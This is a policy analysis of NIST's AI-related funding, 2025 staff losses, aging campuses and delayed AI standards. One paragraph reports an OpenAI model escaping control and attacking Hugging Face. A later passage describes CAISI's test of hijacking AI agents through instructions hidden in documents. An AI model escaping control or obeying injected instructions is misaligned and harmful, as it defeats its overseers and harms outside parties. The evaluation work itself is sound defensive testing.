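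At the same meeting, the committee approved several bills that would give NIST more work. They would direct it to write voluntary guidelines on making federal data usable for training AI, develop voluntary resources for documenting models, support standards for tracing the origin of digital content, run a voluntary program for tracking flaws in AI systems, and improve how data centers' energy and water use is measured. This work would fall to NIST as a whole and not necessarily to the center, but it would compete for some of the same specialists.

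No House floor vote had followed by early December 2026. At the July hearing, Obernolte estimated that the center would eventually need close to $100 million a year. The broad House bill that Cybersecurity Dive describes would provide $300 million over FY2027 to FY2029, an average of $100 million a year. But that bill would also override state AI laws, which Democrats, labor groups and AI safety advocates oppose, so including the center's funding in it may make the funding harder to get. If neither bill becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce them.

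### How much more?

The economic argument for a larger budget is that everyone benefits from better testing methods, but no particular company profits from developing them. As Robusto argues, NIST does foundational work that no single company has the incentive or the position to do alone. A developer that spends $5 million on a better test for dangerous biological knowledge bears the whole cost, while its competitors can copy the test. Customers may also doubt results from a company that grades its own product. A public agency can spread the cost across taxpayers and apply one test to every developer.

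Supporters also point to the growing risks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped control and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte told the hearing that the incident underscored "the urgency of CAISI's mission". It shows why the government might want to test models for such behavior, but a better-funded center might still have missed it, because the center's tests are voluntary and a developer can run a model internally before giving outsiders access.

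The broad coalition behind the FY2025 request is good evidence that industry would mount little organized opposition to a larger budget. It is weaker evidence of how large the budget should be. Companies may like federal testing partly because it is voluntary, and advocacy groups that sign a letter asking for $48 million have not necessarily checked what each million would buy.

Few people in the 2026 debate argued that the center should stay at $10 million. The main argument for restraint is about how quickly the center could use new money. At the FY2027 plan's ratio of about $472,000 for each new position, raising the center's budget from $11 million to $100 million would add about 190 positions, about twice the 93 that NIST had for all its AI work in FY2026. The center could hire fewer people by spending more per person on computing and contracts, but it would still need staff to design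 the tests and supervise the contractors. ABC News reports that the center has already lost staff and has gone months without a permanent director.

NIST has itemized how it would use $27 million, and it could plausibly carry out that plan over a year or two. Nobody has published a comparable plan for $100 million. A larger authorization could still be sensible because it would let appropriators raise the budget in steps as the center filled its posts, without needing a new authorization law each time. Appropriating the full amount at once would risk leaving much of it unspent, as in FY2025.

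## How many people did NIST lose in 2025, and what did they do?

More than 700 people left NIST in 2025, and the agency hired so few replacements that it ended the year 17 percent smaller. Zhang (2026), in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*, took these figures from the records of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. The federal civilian workforce shrank by about 10 percent. NIST lost semiconductor and safety staff as well as people whose work bears on AI, so the total alone is weak evidence of its capacity for AI standards work.

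### Reports of 500 firings, then 73

The hiring freeze of January 2025 stopped NIST from replacing most people who left. It allowed exceptions for purposes such as national security and public safety. Late that month, OPM offered federal employees "deferred resignation". Those who agreed to leave could stop working and keep their full pay until September 30, or until December 31 if they were about to retire.

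The administration then turned to probationary employees, who are typically in their first year and easier to fire than established staff. On February 19, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to about 500 of them. Some had already received verbal notice, but officials had not settled the final number. Axios' *Scoop* put the number at 497, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the semiconductor program, and described the AI center as "gutted". The center was about a year old, and *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) reported that most of its staff were still on probation.

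On Monday, March 3, the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees, about a seventh of the number Axios had reported earlier. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the offices that run the semiconductor program, and none of the 73 were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) described the 42 as people hired under provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act for recruiting scientific, engineering and professional staff, which could include scientists. Both outlets relied on unnamed sources, and neither reported that the AI center had lost its model testers.

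One dismissed employee said that two-thirds of the semiconductor staff lost their jobs that day. If 42 people were two-thirds of the staff, the program would have employed only about 63, which seems low for one handing out large subsidies. The employee's fraction also matches the February plan to remove 67 percent of the program's research and development staff.

Some of the 73 dismissed probationary employees may have returned, so the figure may overstate NIST's permanent losses. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes two court orders that required about 20 agencies to reinstate probationary employees. Higher courts suspended both orders. In September 2025 a judge ruled that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to fire these employees, but Zhang notes that the ruling did not require reinstatement for many of them. GAO does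 not break down the outcome for NIST.

### Retirements, buyouts and unfilled jobs

Most of the people who left NIST left in other ways. In spring 2025 the agency offered early retirement to some employees and lump-sum payments to others who agreed to leave. By May it had about 420 fewer employees, according to budget slides Szakal presented in June. He attributed the reduction to these offers, deferred resignations and the cuts to probationary staff.

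Zhang found that only about 80 people took deferred resignation at NIST in all of 2025, though OPM's records may be missing some. Even if all 80 were among the 420 who had left by May, and none of the 73 fired employees returned, about 270 must have left some other way. Most of them probably took early retirement or buyouts. At least 280 more people left between May and the end of the year.

Deferred resignation therefore accounted for about 11 percent of NIST's 700 departures, compared with 34 percent across the 22 large agencies that GAO studied. Some of the other 620 or so people would have left anyway, since people retire and change jobs every year. Others may have taken early retirement or buyouts, which were also part of the effort to shrink the government.

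Under the hiring freeze, ordinary turnover shrank the workforce. An agency with 3,500 employees that normally loses and replaces 6 percent of them a year would shrink by 210 people if it stopped hiring, even if it fired no one and offered no buyouts. At the science agencies in Zhang's comparison, new employees made up no more than 2 percent of the workforce in 2025. Estimating how much of NIST's loss was ordinary turnover would require its turnover rate before 2025, but Zhang's figures for NIST cover only that year.

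NIST carried out no formal layoffs, which the government calls reductions in force, in 2025, according to OPM's records. Employees expected layoffs that spring, which may have persuaded some to accept an offer to leave. During the government shutdown in October, the Commerce Department and two other departments together issued about 1,300 layoff notices. A court blocked the layoffs, and the law that ended the shutdown canceled the notices.

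### NIST's size before and after

Meyer put NIST's workforce at roughly 3,400 in February 2025, which a 17 percent reduction would bring down to about 2,800. But 3,400 is hard to reconcile with OPM's data. If NIST shrank by 17 percent and new hires were at most 2 percent of its workforce, departures were at most 19 percent. For 700 people to have left, NIST must have started with at least about 3,700, or about 4,100 if it hired no one.

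The totals may differ because the sources counted different groups, for instance if only one included temporary staff. A reasonable range is 3,400 to 4,100 employees before the cuts and 2,800 to 3,400 after. The percentage is more reliable than either headcount because it comes from a single set of records.

The semiconductor program's share of the losses is also uncertain. The 42 program staff fired in March were 6 percent of the year's departures. The true share is probably higher, since others in the program could have resigned or taken a buyout. OPM's total for NIST does not separate them. These losses matter for the subsidies but have little direct effect on AI standards, which depend much more on the Information Technology Laboratory.

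### The laboratory behind much of the AI work

The Information Technology Laboratory studies how to measure AI systems and writes much of the government's cybersecurity guidance. Its director, Kevin Stine, briefed a federal advisory board on January 21, 2026, in a presentation listed as *ITL Updates* (2026). According to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026), Stine said that the laboratory had 289 employees and had lost about 89 over the previous year. If it hired nobody in that time, it had started with about 378 employees and lost 24 percent of them, a larger share than NIST lost as a whole.

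CyberScoop does not specify whether the 289 includes contractors and guest researchers, but it probably includes only federal employees. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the laboratory's Computer Security Division had 95 federal employees and 65 contractors and guests in February 2025. That division would have made up 42 percent of the laboratory before the cuts if Stine counted everybody, or 25 percent if he counted only federal employees. The lower share is more plausible for one of several divisions.

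The 289 probably leaves out the AI center as well. NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology Minutes* (2026), from a March meeting of the agency's outside advisers, treat the center and the laboratory as separate parts of the AI program. The laboratory develops datasets and measures for judging how well AI systems work and how far people can trust them. Even if the center had kept all its staff, NIST would still have had fewer people for this work.

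The best-documented losses are in the Computer Security Division. It had more federal employees than any other division at NIST, and by May 2025 more than a fifth of them, at least 20 people, had left or were leaving. Cybersecurity Dive named four:

| Name | Role at NIST |
|---|---|
| Matthew Scholl | Chief of the division |
| Tim Hall | Led the group for security testing, validation and measurement |
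| David Ferraiolo | Led the group for secure systems and applications |
| David Cooper | Member of the cryptography team |

Scholl had worked at NIST since 2004 and had helped win government support for new encryption that quantum computers should not be able to break. None of the four had "AI" in the name of their post or group, but an AI system is also software, and an attacker may try to steal the model or take control of an AI agent that can send email and run programs. *NIST Cybersecurity Updates* (Boyens and Chua, 2026) lists the identity of AI agents and the security of AI data centers among the laboratory's current work. People who have spent years testing secure systems are useful for both.

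The division's cryptography team lost only Cooper, and a person familiar with the team called it "very solid". Scholl's deputy, Jon Boyens, became the division's acting chief and was permanent chief by June 2026. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official who now runs an AI company, predicted "a significant reduction" in the NIST research that industry could use. David Hawes, who manages the encryption testing program, said in January 2026 that its backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, but that it would have been shorter without the recent departures.

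These 20 or so people account for less than a quarter of the laboratory's 89 losses. The rest worked in other divisions or left the same division later in the year, and neither CyberScoop nor Cybersecurity Dive identifies their fields. Statisticians and AI researchers may be among them, but the public totals don't show whether they are.

### Fewer posts, but more for AI

NIST's budget tables, however, show that AI is the only program in the research account that gained authorized positions between FY2025 and FY2026.

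| Program | Positions, FY2025 | Positions, FY2026 | Change | FTE, FY2025 | FTE, FY2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 81 | 93 | +15% | 67 | 82 |
| Quantum science | 141 | 130 | −8% | 117 | 121 |
| Biotechnology | 163 | 150 | −8% | 135 | 140 |
| Cybersecurity and communications | 341 | 314 | −8% | 283 | 294 |
| Basic measurement | 1,308 | 1,188 | −9% | 1,097 | 1,113 |
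| Neutron research | 218 | 194 | −11% | 172 | 177 |
| Other research | 423 | 381 | −10% | 347 | 354 |
| Total | 2,675 | 2,450 | −8% | 2,218 | 2,281 |

The total number of positions fell by 225, far fewer than the 700 departures, partly because the research account excludes some NIST staff, such as those in the semiconductor program. Departures also leave positions vacant without removing them, and in FY2025 the account had 457 more positions than FTE. For FY2026 NIST planned to reduce that gap to 169, mainly by eliminating positions. Many of these were probably already empty, so removing them brought the tables closer to the number of people working.

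The figure of 2,281 FTE is a plan, while 2,218 is an average for a year in which people were leaving, so the increase doesn't show a recovery. Fewer than 2,218 people were probably still at work when that year ended in September 2025. To average 2,281 over the following year, NIST would have had to hire more than 63 people on top of replacing anyone else who left.

The 12 additional AI positions may not represent 12 new people either. If NIST moves a computer scientist from cybersecurity to AI, the AI program gains a position without the agency hiring anyone. During a hiring freeze, such a transfer would be much easier than recruiting from outside. It could still increase AI work, though cybersecurity would have one fewer scientist. The tables list only each program's total, so they don't show which positions were filled by transfers and which by new hires.

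### The people an AI project borrows

An AI program can gain positions and still become less able to finish its work, because many of the people it needs belong to other programs. Suppose NIST wants to write a standard test for AI agents that handle email. Two computer scientists in the AI program build the test. A statistician from basic measurement calculates how many trials the test needs and its margin of error. A security engineer from the cybersecurity program designs attacks on the agents, and a contracting officer in the central administration buys computing time.

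Now suppose that the statistician retires, the engineer takes a buyout and the contracting officer resigns, while NIST adds a third computer scientist. The project then has nobody to calculate the margin of error, design the attacks or sign the contract, even though the budget table shows the AI program growing by half. The new computer scientist could learn some of this work, but slowly, and probably without help from the people who left.

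The losses in computer security make the engineer's departure in this example realistic. The evidence for the administrator's departure is indirect. Zhang found that science agencies as a group lost the most people in administration and in program management and analysis. Banovic (2025), in *VCAT Safety Briefing*, reported that NIST's workplace safety office shrank from 69 people to 62 between January and June 2025. It lost its chief, two senior radiation specialists and a fire protection engineer, among others, while taking on more of the agency's safety inspections. Banovic said that service had not yet suffered but that "a few more key departures" could change that. Most AI testing needs little help from radiation specialists, but the case shows how a small support office can depend on a few people.

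Administrative work also grew in 2026, because NIST staff must manage the grants that come with that year's earmarks. NIST may spend 1 percent of the construction earmarks, about $2.6 million, on administration, but none of the research earmarks. Employees who process these grants have less time for the agency's own agreements and purchases.

A shortage of administrators explains at most a small part of why NIST left so much AI money unspent in FY2025, since quantum science and biotechnology use the same central contract and grant offices and had no such trouble.

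### Hiring in 2026

NIST's policy for 2026 was to avoid forced cuts and let its workforce shrink through ordinary departures. At the March meeting, the agency's leaders and advisers discussed slowing recruitment in "non-priority areas" and spending less on grants and contracts. Stine had said at the January briefing that critical and emerging technologies, which include AI, would be his laboratory's top priority and would get adequate resources.

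This policy protects AI positions better than it protects the work that supports them. Under natural attrition, managers cannot choose who leaves, but they can choose which vacancies to fill first. An opening for an AI scientist may get quick approval while one for a statistician waits, even if the statistician would do more to improve an AI test.

There is little evidence of recruitment in 2026. GAO reported in June that the administration had extended the hiring freeze indefinitely, with exceptions. Zhang's March update, which added data for January, found that most science agencies were still losing people. NIST's plan to raise its AI program from 67 FTE to 82 in FY2026 therefore depended on recruiting or transferring staff while the rest of the agency was under pressure to shrink. ABC News reported in November that the AI center had lost staff, which suggests that at least part of the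 program was struggling to keep its existing staff.

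## How bad are NIST's buildings, and does AI work depend on them?

NIST's buildings are in poor repair, and modernizing them would cost about $5 billion. Their condition mainly affects scientists whose instruments need steady temperatures, clean air and reliable power. It limits AI testing much less, because most of that work needs computers, which can be in another organization's data center. AI work that depends on physical measurements is more likely to be affected.

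### Two aging campuses

NIST broke ground in Boulder, Colorado, in 1951 and at its present headquarters in Gaithersburg, Maryland, in 1961. Most of the Gaithersburg buildings date from the early to mid 1960s, when the agency moved out of Washington, according to Physics Today's *Urgent measures are needed to shore up NIST’s crumbling facilities*. Vanek (2026) counted 98 buildings with 4.6 million square feet of floor space in *NIST Facilities and Boulder Campus Wildfire Preparedness*. Some are much newer, such as the Advanced Measurement Laboratory, which was completed in 2004 and has two wings entirely underground and tight control over temperature, humidity and vibration.

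In its appropriations act for 2021, Congress asked for an independent assessment of NIST's campuses. NIST asked the National Academies, a nonprofit body that advises the government on science, to carry it out. The National Academies' committee met 12 times over 18 months, MeriTalk reported. Its members visited the laboratories, questioned staff and reviewed NIST's project documents and cost estimates.

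The National Academies' *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs* (2023) found that 63 percent of NIST's research facilities and 69 percent of its other facilities fell below the Commerce Department's standard for acceptable condition. These shares probably understate the problem for scientists, because the index behind them does not fully capture whether a building suits its present use. A laboratory restored to its 1965 specifications could meet the standard and still be too unstable for a modern experiment. The assessment's $834 million estimate for deferred maintenance has the same limit, because that work would only return the buildings to their original condition, as Nextgov's *NIST Facilities ‘Well Overdue’ for Modernization, Report Says* (2023) explained.

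The committee gave many examples. A flood destroyed a Kibble balance, an instrument that had helped redefine the kilogram. Dry air in an unrenovated workspace repeatedly delayed sensors that two national laboratories needed for identifying nuclear materials. A prize-winning quantum experiment was delayed 18 months for lack of a suitable room. Pipes at Gaithersburg leaked 50,000 to 70,000 gallons of water a day, and the power in Boulder failed about once a month.

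Staff told the committee that such problems reduced their efficiency by 10 to 40 percent, typically about 20 percent. These are the staff's own estimates, and those whose experiments were ruined may have been the most eager to give them. NIST still had no good measurement three years later. At their March 2026 meeting, the agency's leaders and outside advisers discussed finding a way to quantify how poor facilities affect its mission, according to NIST's minutes.

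### Mold, blackouts and a growing backlog

The Washington Post reported in March 2024 that NIST's campuses had black mold, repeated blackouts, leaks, floods and unreliable internet. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people, including current and former employees and Biden administration officials, according to a Daily Caller News Foundation summary. In January 2024, a National Academies panel concluded that the physics laboratories in Boulder needed hundreds of millions of dollars for repairs and modernization, according to FacilitiesNet's *Maintenance Woes Hamper NIST Laboratories*.

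As of March 2026, NIST estimated its maintenance backlog at $1.7 billion, about twice the 2023 figure. Construction prices rose in those years, and NIST may also have counted more kinds of work, so the buildings have not necessarily become twice as bad. The campuses scored 72 out of 100 on NIST's condition index, where 90 or more counts as excellent, and many buildings scored well below 70.

Other agencies also have research buildings in poor condition. AIP reported on a White House assessment that rated about half of federal research facilities as poor or critical. The condition of NIST's buildings therefore does not by itself show that Congress or the White House has singled out its standards work.

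### The construction account

The table separates NIST's own share of the construction account from the earmarks, in millions of dollars.

| | Earmarks | NIST maintenance and repair | NIST major construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | 80.2 | 87.8 | 0 |
| FY2025 | 0 | 87.8 | 0 |
| FY2026 | 257.9 | 128.0 | 0 |
| FY2027, president's request | 0 | 87.8 | 0 |
| FY2027, House version | 0 | 87.8 | 0 |
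| National Academies' yearly target (2022 dollars) | – | 120–150 | 300–400 |

The FY2024 amounts come from a March budget presentation by NIST (2026), and the amounts for later years come from Gates and Szakal. According to Vanek, NIST last received money for major construction in 2018.

Two-thirds of the account's $385.9 million for FY2026 went to outside construction projects. If NIST could keep the full amount, it would come close to $420 million, the lower end of the Academies' combined target. In 2023, the Academies urged NIST and the Commerce Department to consider ways to stop construction money from going to other organizations, but earmarks for outside projects have since more than tripled.

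NIST probably would not get the money if Congress abolished the earmarks. When the earmarks disappeared in FY2025, NIST's own share stayed at $87.8 million. Members request earmarks for particular projects, often in their own districts, and have less reason to push for a new water main in Gaithersburg.

Only part of NIST's own share goes to reducing the backlog. In FY2025, about $53 million paid for routine maintenance, leaving $34 million for overdue repairs. The FY2026 increase raised the repair money to about $75 million. Vanek compared this with a list of the most essential projects, which would cost $678 million. Assuming stable prices and no new breakdowns, NIST could finish that list in nine years at the FY2026 rate, compared with 20 years at the FY2025 rate.

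The FY2027 request would return to the slower rate. Of the $87.8 million, $53.8 million would cover operating costs and $33.9 million would go to six groups of projects:

| Project | $ million |
|---|---|
| Automated controls in the Advanced Measurement Laboratory | 8.6 |
| Heating, ventilation and air conditioning | 7.7 |
| Emergency repairs | 5.5 |
| Elevators | 5.5 |
| Roofs and exterior waterproofing | 4.0 |
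| Fire alarms and other safety work | 2.6 |

The central utility plant at Gaithersburg, which supplies the campus, is past the end of its expected life but is not on the list. NIST planned to use FY2026 money to start renovating it in phases, and later phases will need more money. According to its budget submission, NIST would delay lower-priority projects and spread the others over a longer period.

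Vanek was generous in describing NIST's FY2026 maintenance budget of $128.0 million as "aligned" with the Academies' target of $120 million to $150 million. The target is in 2022 dollars, and even 10 percent inflation would raise its lower end to $132 million, more than NIST received. The Academies' committee also warned that the range might be seriously understated and recommended starting at $150 million.

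The funding gap for major construction is far larger. The Academies endorsed, with conditions, a draft NIST plan for 30 projects costing $5.1 billion in 2022 dollars. The plan would take about 13 years at $400 million a year, or 17 at $300 million. NIST wrote the plan and would benefit from it, but the Academies' committee reviewed the cost estimates in detail and found them appropriate for an early stage of planning. With no annual budget for major construction, NIST could not pay for any of the projects, even if the true cost were half the estimate.

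### Where the AI center runs its tests

The AI center did not need a vibration-free room to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It could download the model but needed powerful computers to run it. The center, reporting under its second name, CAISI (2026), said it used Nvidia's H200 and B200 data-center chips through a cloud service. To check its setup, it first reproduced a score that DeepSeek had published. It then ran nine sets of tasks, including a private programming test it had written.

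Another of the center's tests measures whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the documents it reads. The staff built a replica of Google's office programs for the test and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, according to slides from NIST (2026). The test needs programmers and computing time but no physical test site.

Outsiders cannot download a developer's closed model, so the center relies on voluntary agreements for access, often to versions with some or all of their safeguards removed. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, so the leaking roofs in Gaithersburg evidently did not prevent this work.

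Good test data can be harder to obtain than floor space. If the test questions were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization more than ability. In July 2026 NIST introduced the AI Technology Evaluation platform. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that it would use exclusive data to grade models.

Of the campus's faults, bad internet connections are probably the most likely to interrupt this kind of work. The National Academies found that NIST's computer networks also had a significant maintenance backlog. An outage can stop staff from starting a test or reading the results, though a job already running in the cloud can continue.

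NIST's plans for expanding the center support the same conclusion. The $16.05 million increase in the FY2027 request includes nothing for land, buildings or rent.

### Rooms and computers for secret work

Some tests do need special facilities. The best questions for testing whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent may draw on classified knowledge, and a correct answer may itself be secret. The center's staff then need security clearances, a room protected against eavesdropping and computers cut off from the public internet.

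The center can turn to agencies that already have such facilities. It leads a taskforce on AI and national security whose members include the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency (NSA). The center's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments. By August the NSA was taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing program, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

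It is less clear who owns the rooms and machines. According to NIST's March minutes, the agency provides "the infrastructure" that the NSA and others use to probe models, but that could equally mean testing software or a secure computer room. Neither the minutes nor the announcement of the agreements includes an inventory. The center can apparently arrange classified tests, but it is unknown how many it can run at once.

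Borrowed computing capacity may be scarce. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says shortages of classified computing have delayed or killed federal AI projects. This point is mainly about agencies that want to use AI, but a team that wants to test a model could have to wait for the same machines.

FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes giving an enlarged center its own secure computers. IAPS, which published the same proposal, recommends a modest cluster built to the highest level on a common security scale, which is meant to resist attacks by the most capable governments. The center would also have formal access to classified rooms and computers at the energy and defense departments. Setting up the enlarged center would cost $155 million to $275 million, about six to ten times the $27 million the administration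 requested for the existing center in FY2027.

NIST's bad utilities could disrupt a center with its own computing cluster, because clusters need steady power and a lot of cooling. In 2023 the utility plants on both campuses had no reserve capacity, and the Gaithersburg plant could not provide backup generators for laboratories. NIST would have to improve the utilities first or put the cluster somewhere else.

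### AI work that needs a laboratory

NIST presents AI as one of the reasons to modernize its campuses. According to the March minutes' summary of its strategy, fields "like AI and Quantum" need high power, precise control of temperature and humidity, and isolation from vibration. Quantum experiments need all of these, but a language model needs only the power and some of the cooling, which the data center provides.

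Vanek presented four renovation projects as priorities. Two would repair utilities for the whole campus. The third would modernize a building for radiation measurements used in medicine, nuclear energy and national security, and the fourth would modernize a wing for quantum science and advanced communications. None is specifically for AI, although AI staff would benefit from better utilities.

NIST's Communications Technology Laboratory records radio signals and publishes the data so that companies can train AI models to manage wireless networks. More than 470 partners in industry and universities have used over 1,000 of its datasets. The recordings require calibrated equipment. If a change in room temperature makes an instrument drift, the error goes into the data, and a model could learn it.

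Testing robots also takes physical space. To develop a standard test for an AI-guided arm that picks metal parts out of a bin, for example, NIST engineers might run the arm 500 times under fixed lighting and track each movement with calibrated cameras. They could develop some of the procedure in simulation, but they would need real trials to find out whether the simulation was right. A flooded floor could stop that project for weeks. It could also stop tests of the sensors that autonomous vehicles use to detect pedestrians.

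NIST also measures the materials and tiny structures in computer chips. The Advanced Measurement Laboratory has a clean room for making very small devices, and work on the laboratory's automated controls is the largest project in the FY2027 repair plan. NIST's chip measurements could eventually help manufacturers make better AI chips, but they have little to do with testing chatbots.

Only some tests of AI models' chemical and biological risks need a laboratory. In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the first benchmark from the company's partnership with the center. Evaluators can give a model written problems without entering a laboratory, but testing whether a novice could carry out a procedure with the model's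 help requires lab benches, safety staff and harmless substitutes for the dangerous materials. The energy department and the National Institutes of Health, another taskforce member, have laboratories that might host such a study.

NIST's biotechnology program combines AI with automated experiments, so the condition of its buildings can directly affect that work. The National Academies found that unstable temperature and humidity had prevented some critical biotechnology measurements. If an AI system proposes a better way to grow cells, a scientist whose lab warms up every afternoon will have trouble telling whether it works.

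Much of NIST's work on standards for AI in factories, vehicles and laboratories is outside its AI budget line, so bad buildings could delay those standards while the AI center's output stayed the same.

### Overhead, hiring and lost time

NIST's AI program helps pay to run the campus, but it does not pay directly for work such as a new roof, because Congress funds buildings and research through separate accounts. NIST puts an internal "tax" on research spending to operate its facilities, and the National Academies found that this tax had covered a growing share of the operating cost over 20 years. A one-percentage-point increase in the rate, applied to the whole AI line, would take $560,000 of the FY2026 appropriation. That is nearly enough for the salaries and benefits of three of the new staff in the FY2027 plan.

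Repairs and AI can also compete for attention in Congress. In May 2024, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, was seeking large increases for both after a budget cut had forced the agency to freeze hiring. Taylor (2024), in *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*, reported that NIST had also reduced its number of students and postdocs. Congress provided neither increase for FY2025. For FY2026 it added money for both, while the FY2027 request would take back the building money and give AI more. It is hard to tell whether either increase came at the other's expense. Congress could have paid for both with a small part of that year's earmarks.

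The National Academies concluded that poor facilities hurt NIST's ability to recruit and keep talented people. That is plausible for a physicist choosing between NIST's Boulder labs and a new university laboratory. An AI tester may care about the office too, but a better one at NIST probably wouldn't persuade them to turn down twice the pay elsewhere. Even at NIST's research reactor, which has had years of repairs and shutdowns, the director blamed government pay for the shortage of operators.

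If the typical 20 percent loss of efficiency applied to the AI program's 67 FTE, NIST would lose the work of about 13 people a year, nearly as many as the program's 14 missing FTE in FY2025. The real loss is probably much smaller, because programmers can work from home during a blackout or when wildfire risk closes the Boulder campus, and cloud computers in other states will keep running. Interrupted experiments, by contrast, may have to be restarted.

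## Which AI standards work was delayed, narrowed or dropped?

NIST appears to have dropped one major piece of AI guidance, on preventing the misuse of powerful models, after a second draft in January 2025. Several other projects remain unfinished, including the revision of the AI Risk Management Framework and a zero draft about testing. NIST still released at least five documents on AI between August and November 2026, three of them drafts for public comment.

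### What NIST was told to do

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, gave NIST many AI tasks. Most were due within 270 days, by July 26, 2024, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025). President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. His AI Action Plan, released on July 23, 2025, recommends more than 90 actions across the government. NIST must lead 31 of them and support 15, according to its *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026).

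The table covers the main tasks. A dash means that NIST's own lists give no date for the task.

| Source | Task | Deadline | Result | Date of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Companion to the risk framework for generative AI | July 26, 2024 | Final document | July 26, 2024 |
| 2023 order | Secure software practices for generative AI | July 26, 2024 | Final document | July 26, 2024 |
| 2023 order | Plan for international work on AI standards | July 26, 2024 | Final document | July 26, 2024 |
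| 2023 order | Guidelines for developers of powerful models | July 26, 2024 | Two drafts on misuse | July 2024, January 2025 |
| 2023 order | Report on labeling and detecting synthetic content | – | Final report | November 20, 2024 |
| 2025 plan | Remove certain topics from the risk framework | – | Revision in progress | August 2026 |
| 2025 plan | Guidelines to help agencies evaluate AI | – | Draft; comments closed | March 31, 2026 |
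| 2025 plan | Evaluations of Chinese models | – | Reports on DeepSeek models | By April 2026 |
| 2025 plan | Security standards for AI data centers | – | Work plan | March 2026 |
| 2025 plan | Deepfake benchmark for forensic examiners | – | First test kit scheduled | September 2026 |
| 2025 plan | Better response to AI incidents | – | Voluntary practices; workshop report | October and November 2026 |
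| 2026 order | Replace the term "artificial intelligence" | – | "SI" in new documents | By November 2026 |

NIST finished three documents on the day they were due, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). It also released Dioptra, free software for testing how well AI systems withstand attacks. A budget cut had forced NIST to freeze hiring that year. The shortage of money evidently did not stop work that had a fixed deadline and strong White House support.

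However, meeting the deadline may have delayed other projects. In 2025 a former NIST official told Cybersecurity Dive that employees were "already overworked" and lacked the resources for everything presidents and Congress had assigned them. This is the most direct testimony of a resource shortage at NIST, but the official was speaking about departures from the Computer Security Division and did not name an AI document that was late as a result.

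The Action Plan added to NIST's workload. NIST planned 82 FTE for its AI program in FY2026, fewer than two for each of the 46 actions even if those staff had worked on nothing else. The real ratio is unknown because other parts of NIST share the work and some actions are small. It is also hard to call most of these tasks late, because they have no deadlines. An unfinished standard for data centers, for example, could be behind schedule or just difficult.

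### The misuse guidelines

A "dual-use foundation model" is a general-purpose AI model powerful enough to pose serious security risks as well as do useful work. NIST released its first draft on managing those risks on the deadline in July 2024, and comments closed on September 9. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), came out about four months after comments closed, in the last days of the Biden administration. Comments on that version closed on March 15, 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. At the earlier pace, another version could have appeared that summer, but NIST does not seem to have published one or announced that it had dropped the project.

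A change of policy is the best explanation. The order behind the guidelines was rescinded before the comment period ended, and Lutnick reorganized the AI center in June. The draft, numbered AI 800-1, was missing from the list of the center's guidelines that NIST showed its outside advisers in March 2026. That list included AI 800-2 on automated evaluations, AI 800-3 on statistics, and AI 800-4 on monitoring AI systems after release, so the center had staff who could write guidance, but they were working on other subjects.

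NIST also left a quarter of its AI appropriation unspent in FY2025, the year it would have finished the guidelines. It may still have been short of particular people, because a document can stall when its main authors leave. Such departures would explain a delay better than they explain the project's absence from the March 2026 list.

The law did not require NIST to stop. A 2020 act of Congress, cited in NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, directs the agency to support guidelines for trustworthy AI, and it stayed in force after Trump rescinded Biden's order. NIST has since returned to part of the subject. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released on November 24, is the draft on uplift now open for comment. A developer could measure uplift to judge how much a model would help a criminal, but measuring that risk is a narrower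 task than managing it.

### Revisions and standards still in progress

Under the Action Plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). More than a year later, in August 2026, the online copy still carried a notice that a revision was in progress.

Lack of money is an unlikely reason for the delay, because one editor could find and delete the references in a few days. Policy prompted the revision and probably also determines how long it takes. NIST may be making larger changes, or officials may have been slow to approve the text. In March NIST listed the revised framework among documents meant to advance the administration's priorities in important fields, which suggests that the changes go beyond deletions.

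The data center standards are harder to classify. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST share the lead. In March 2026, NIST planned to hold a workshop, find the gaps in existing standards and then draft a baseline with optional stronger protections. NIST must weigh security against construction delays and the difficulty of upgrading a building later. Such choices would take time even with ample staff, but the work also depends on computer security specialists, and the division that employs many of them had lost a fifth of its federal staff. Technical difficulty, the number of agencies involved and a shortage of experts are all plausible causes of delay, and NIST's plan doesn't show which matters most.

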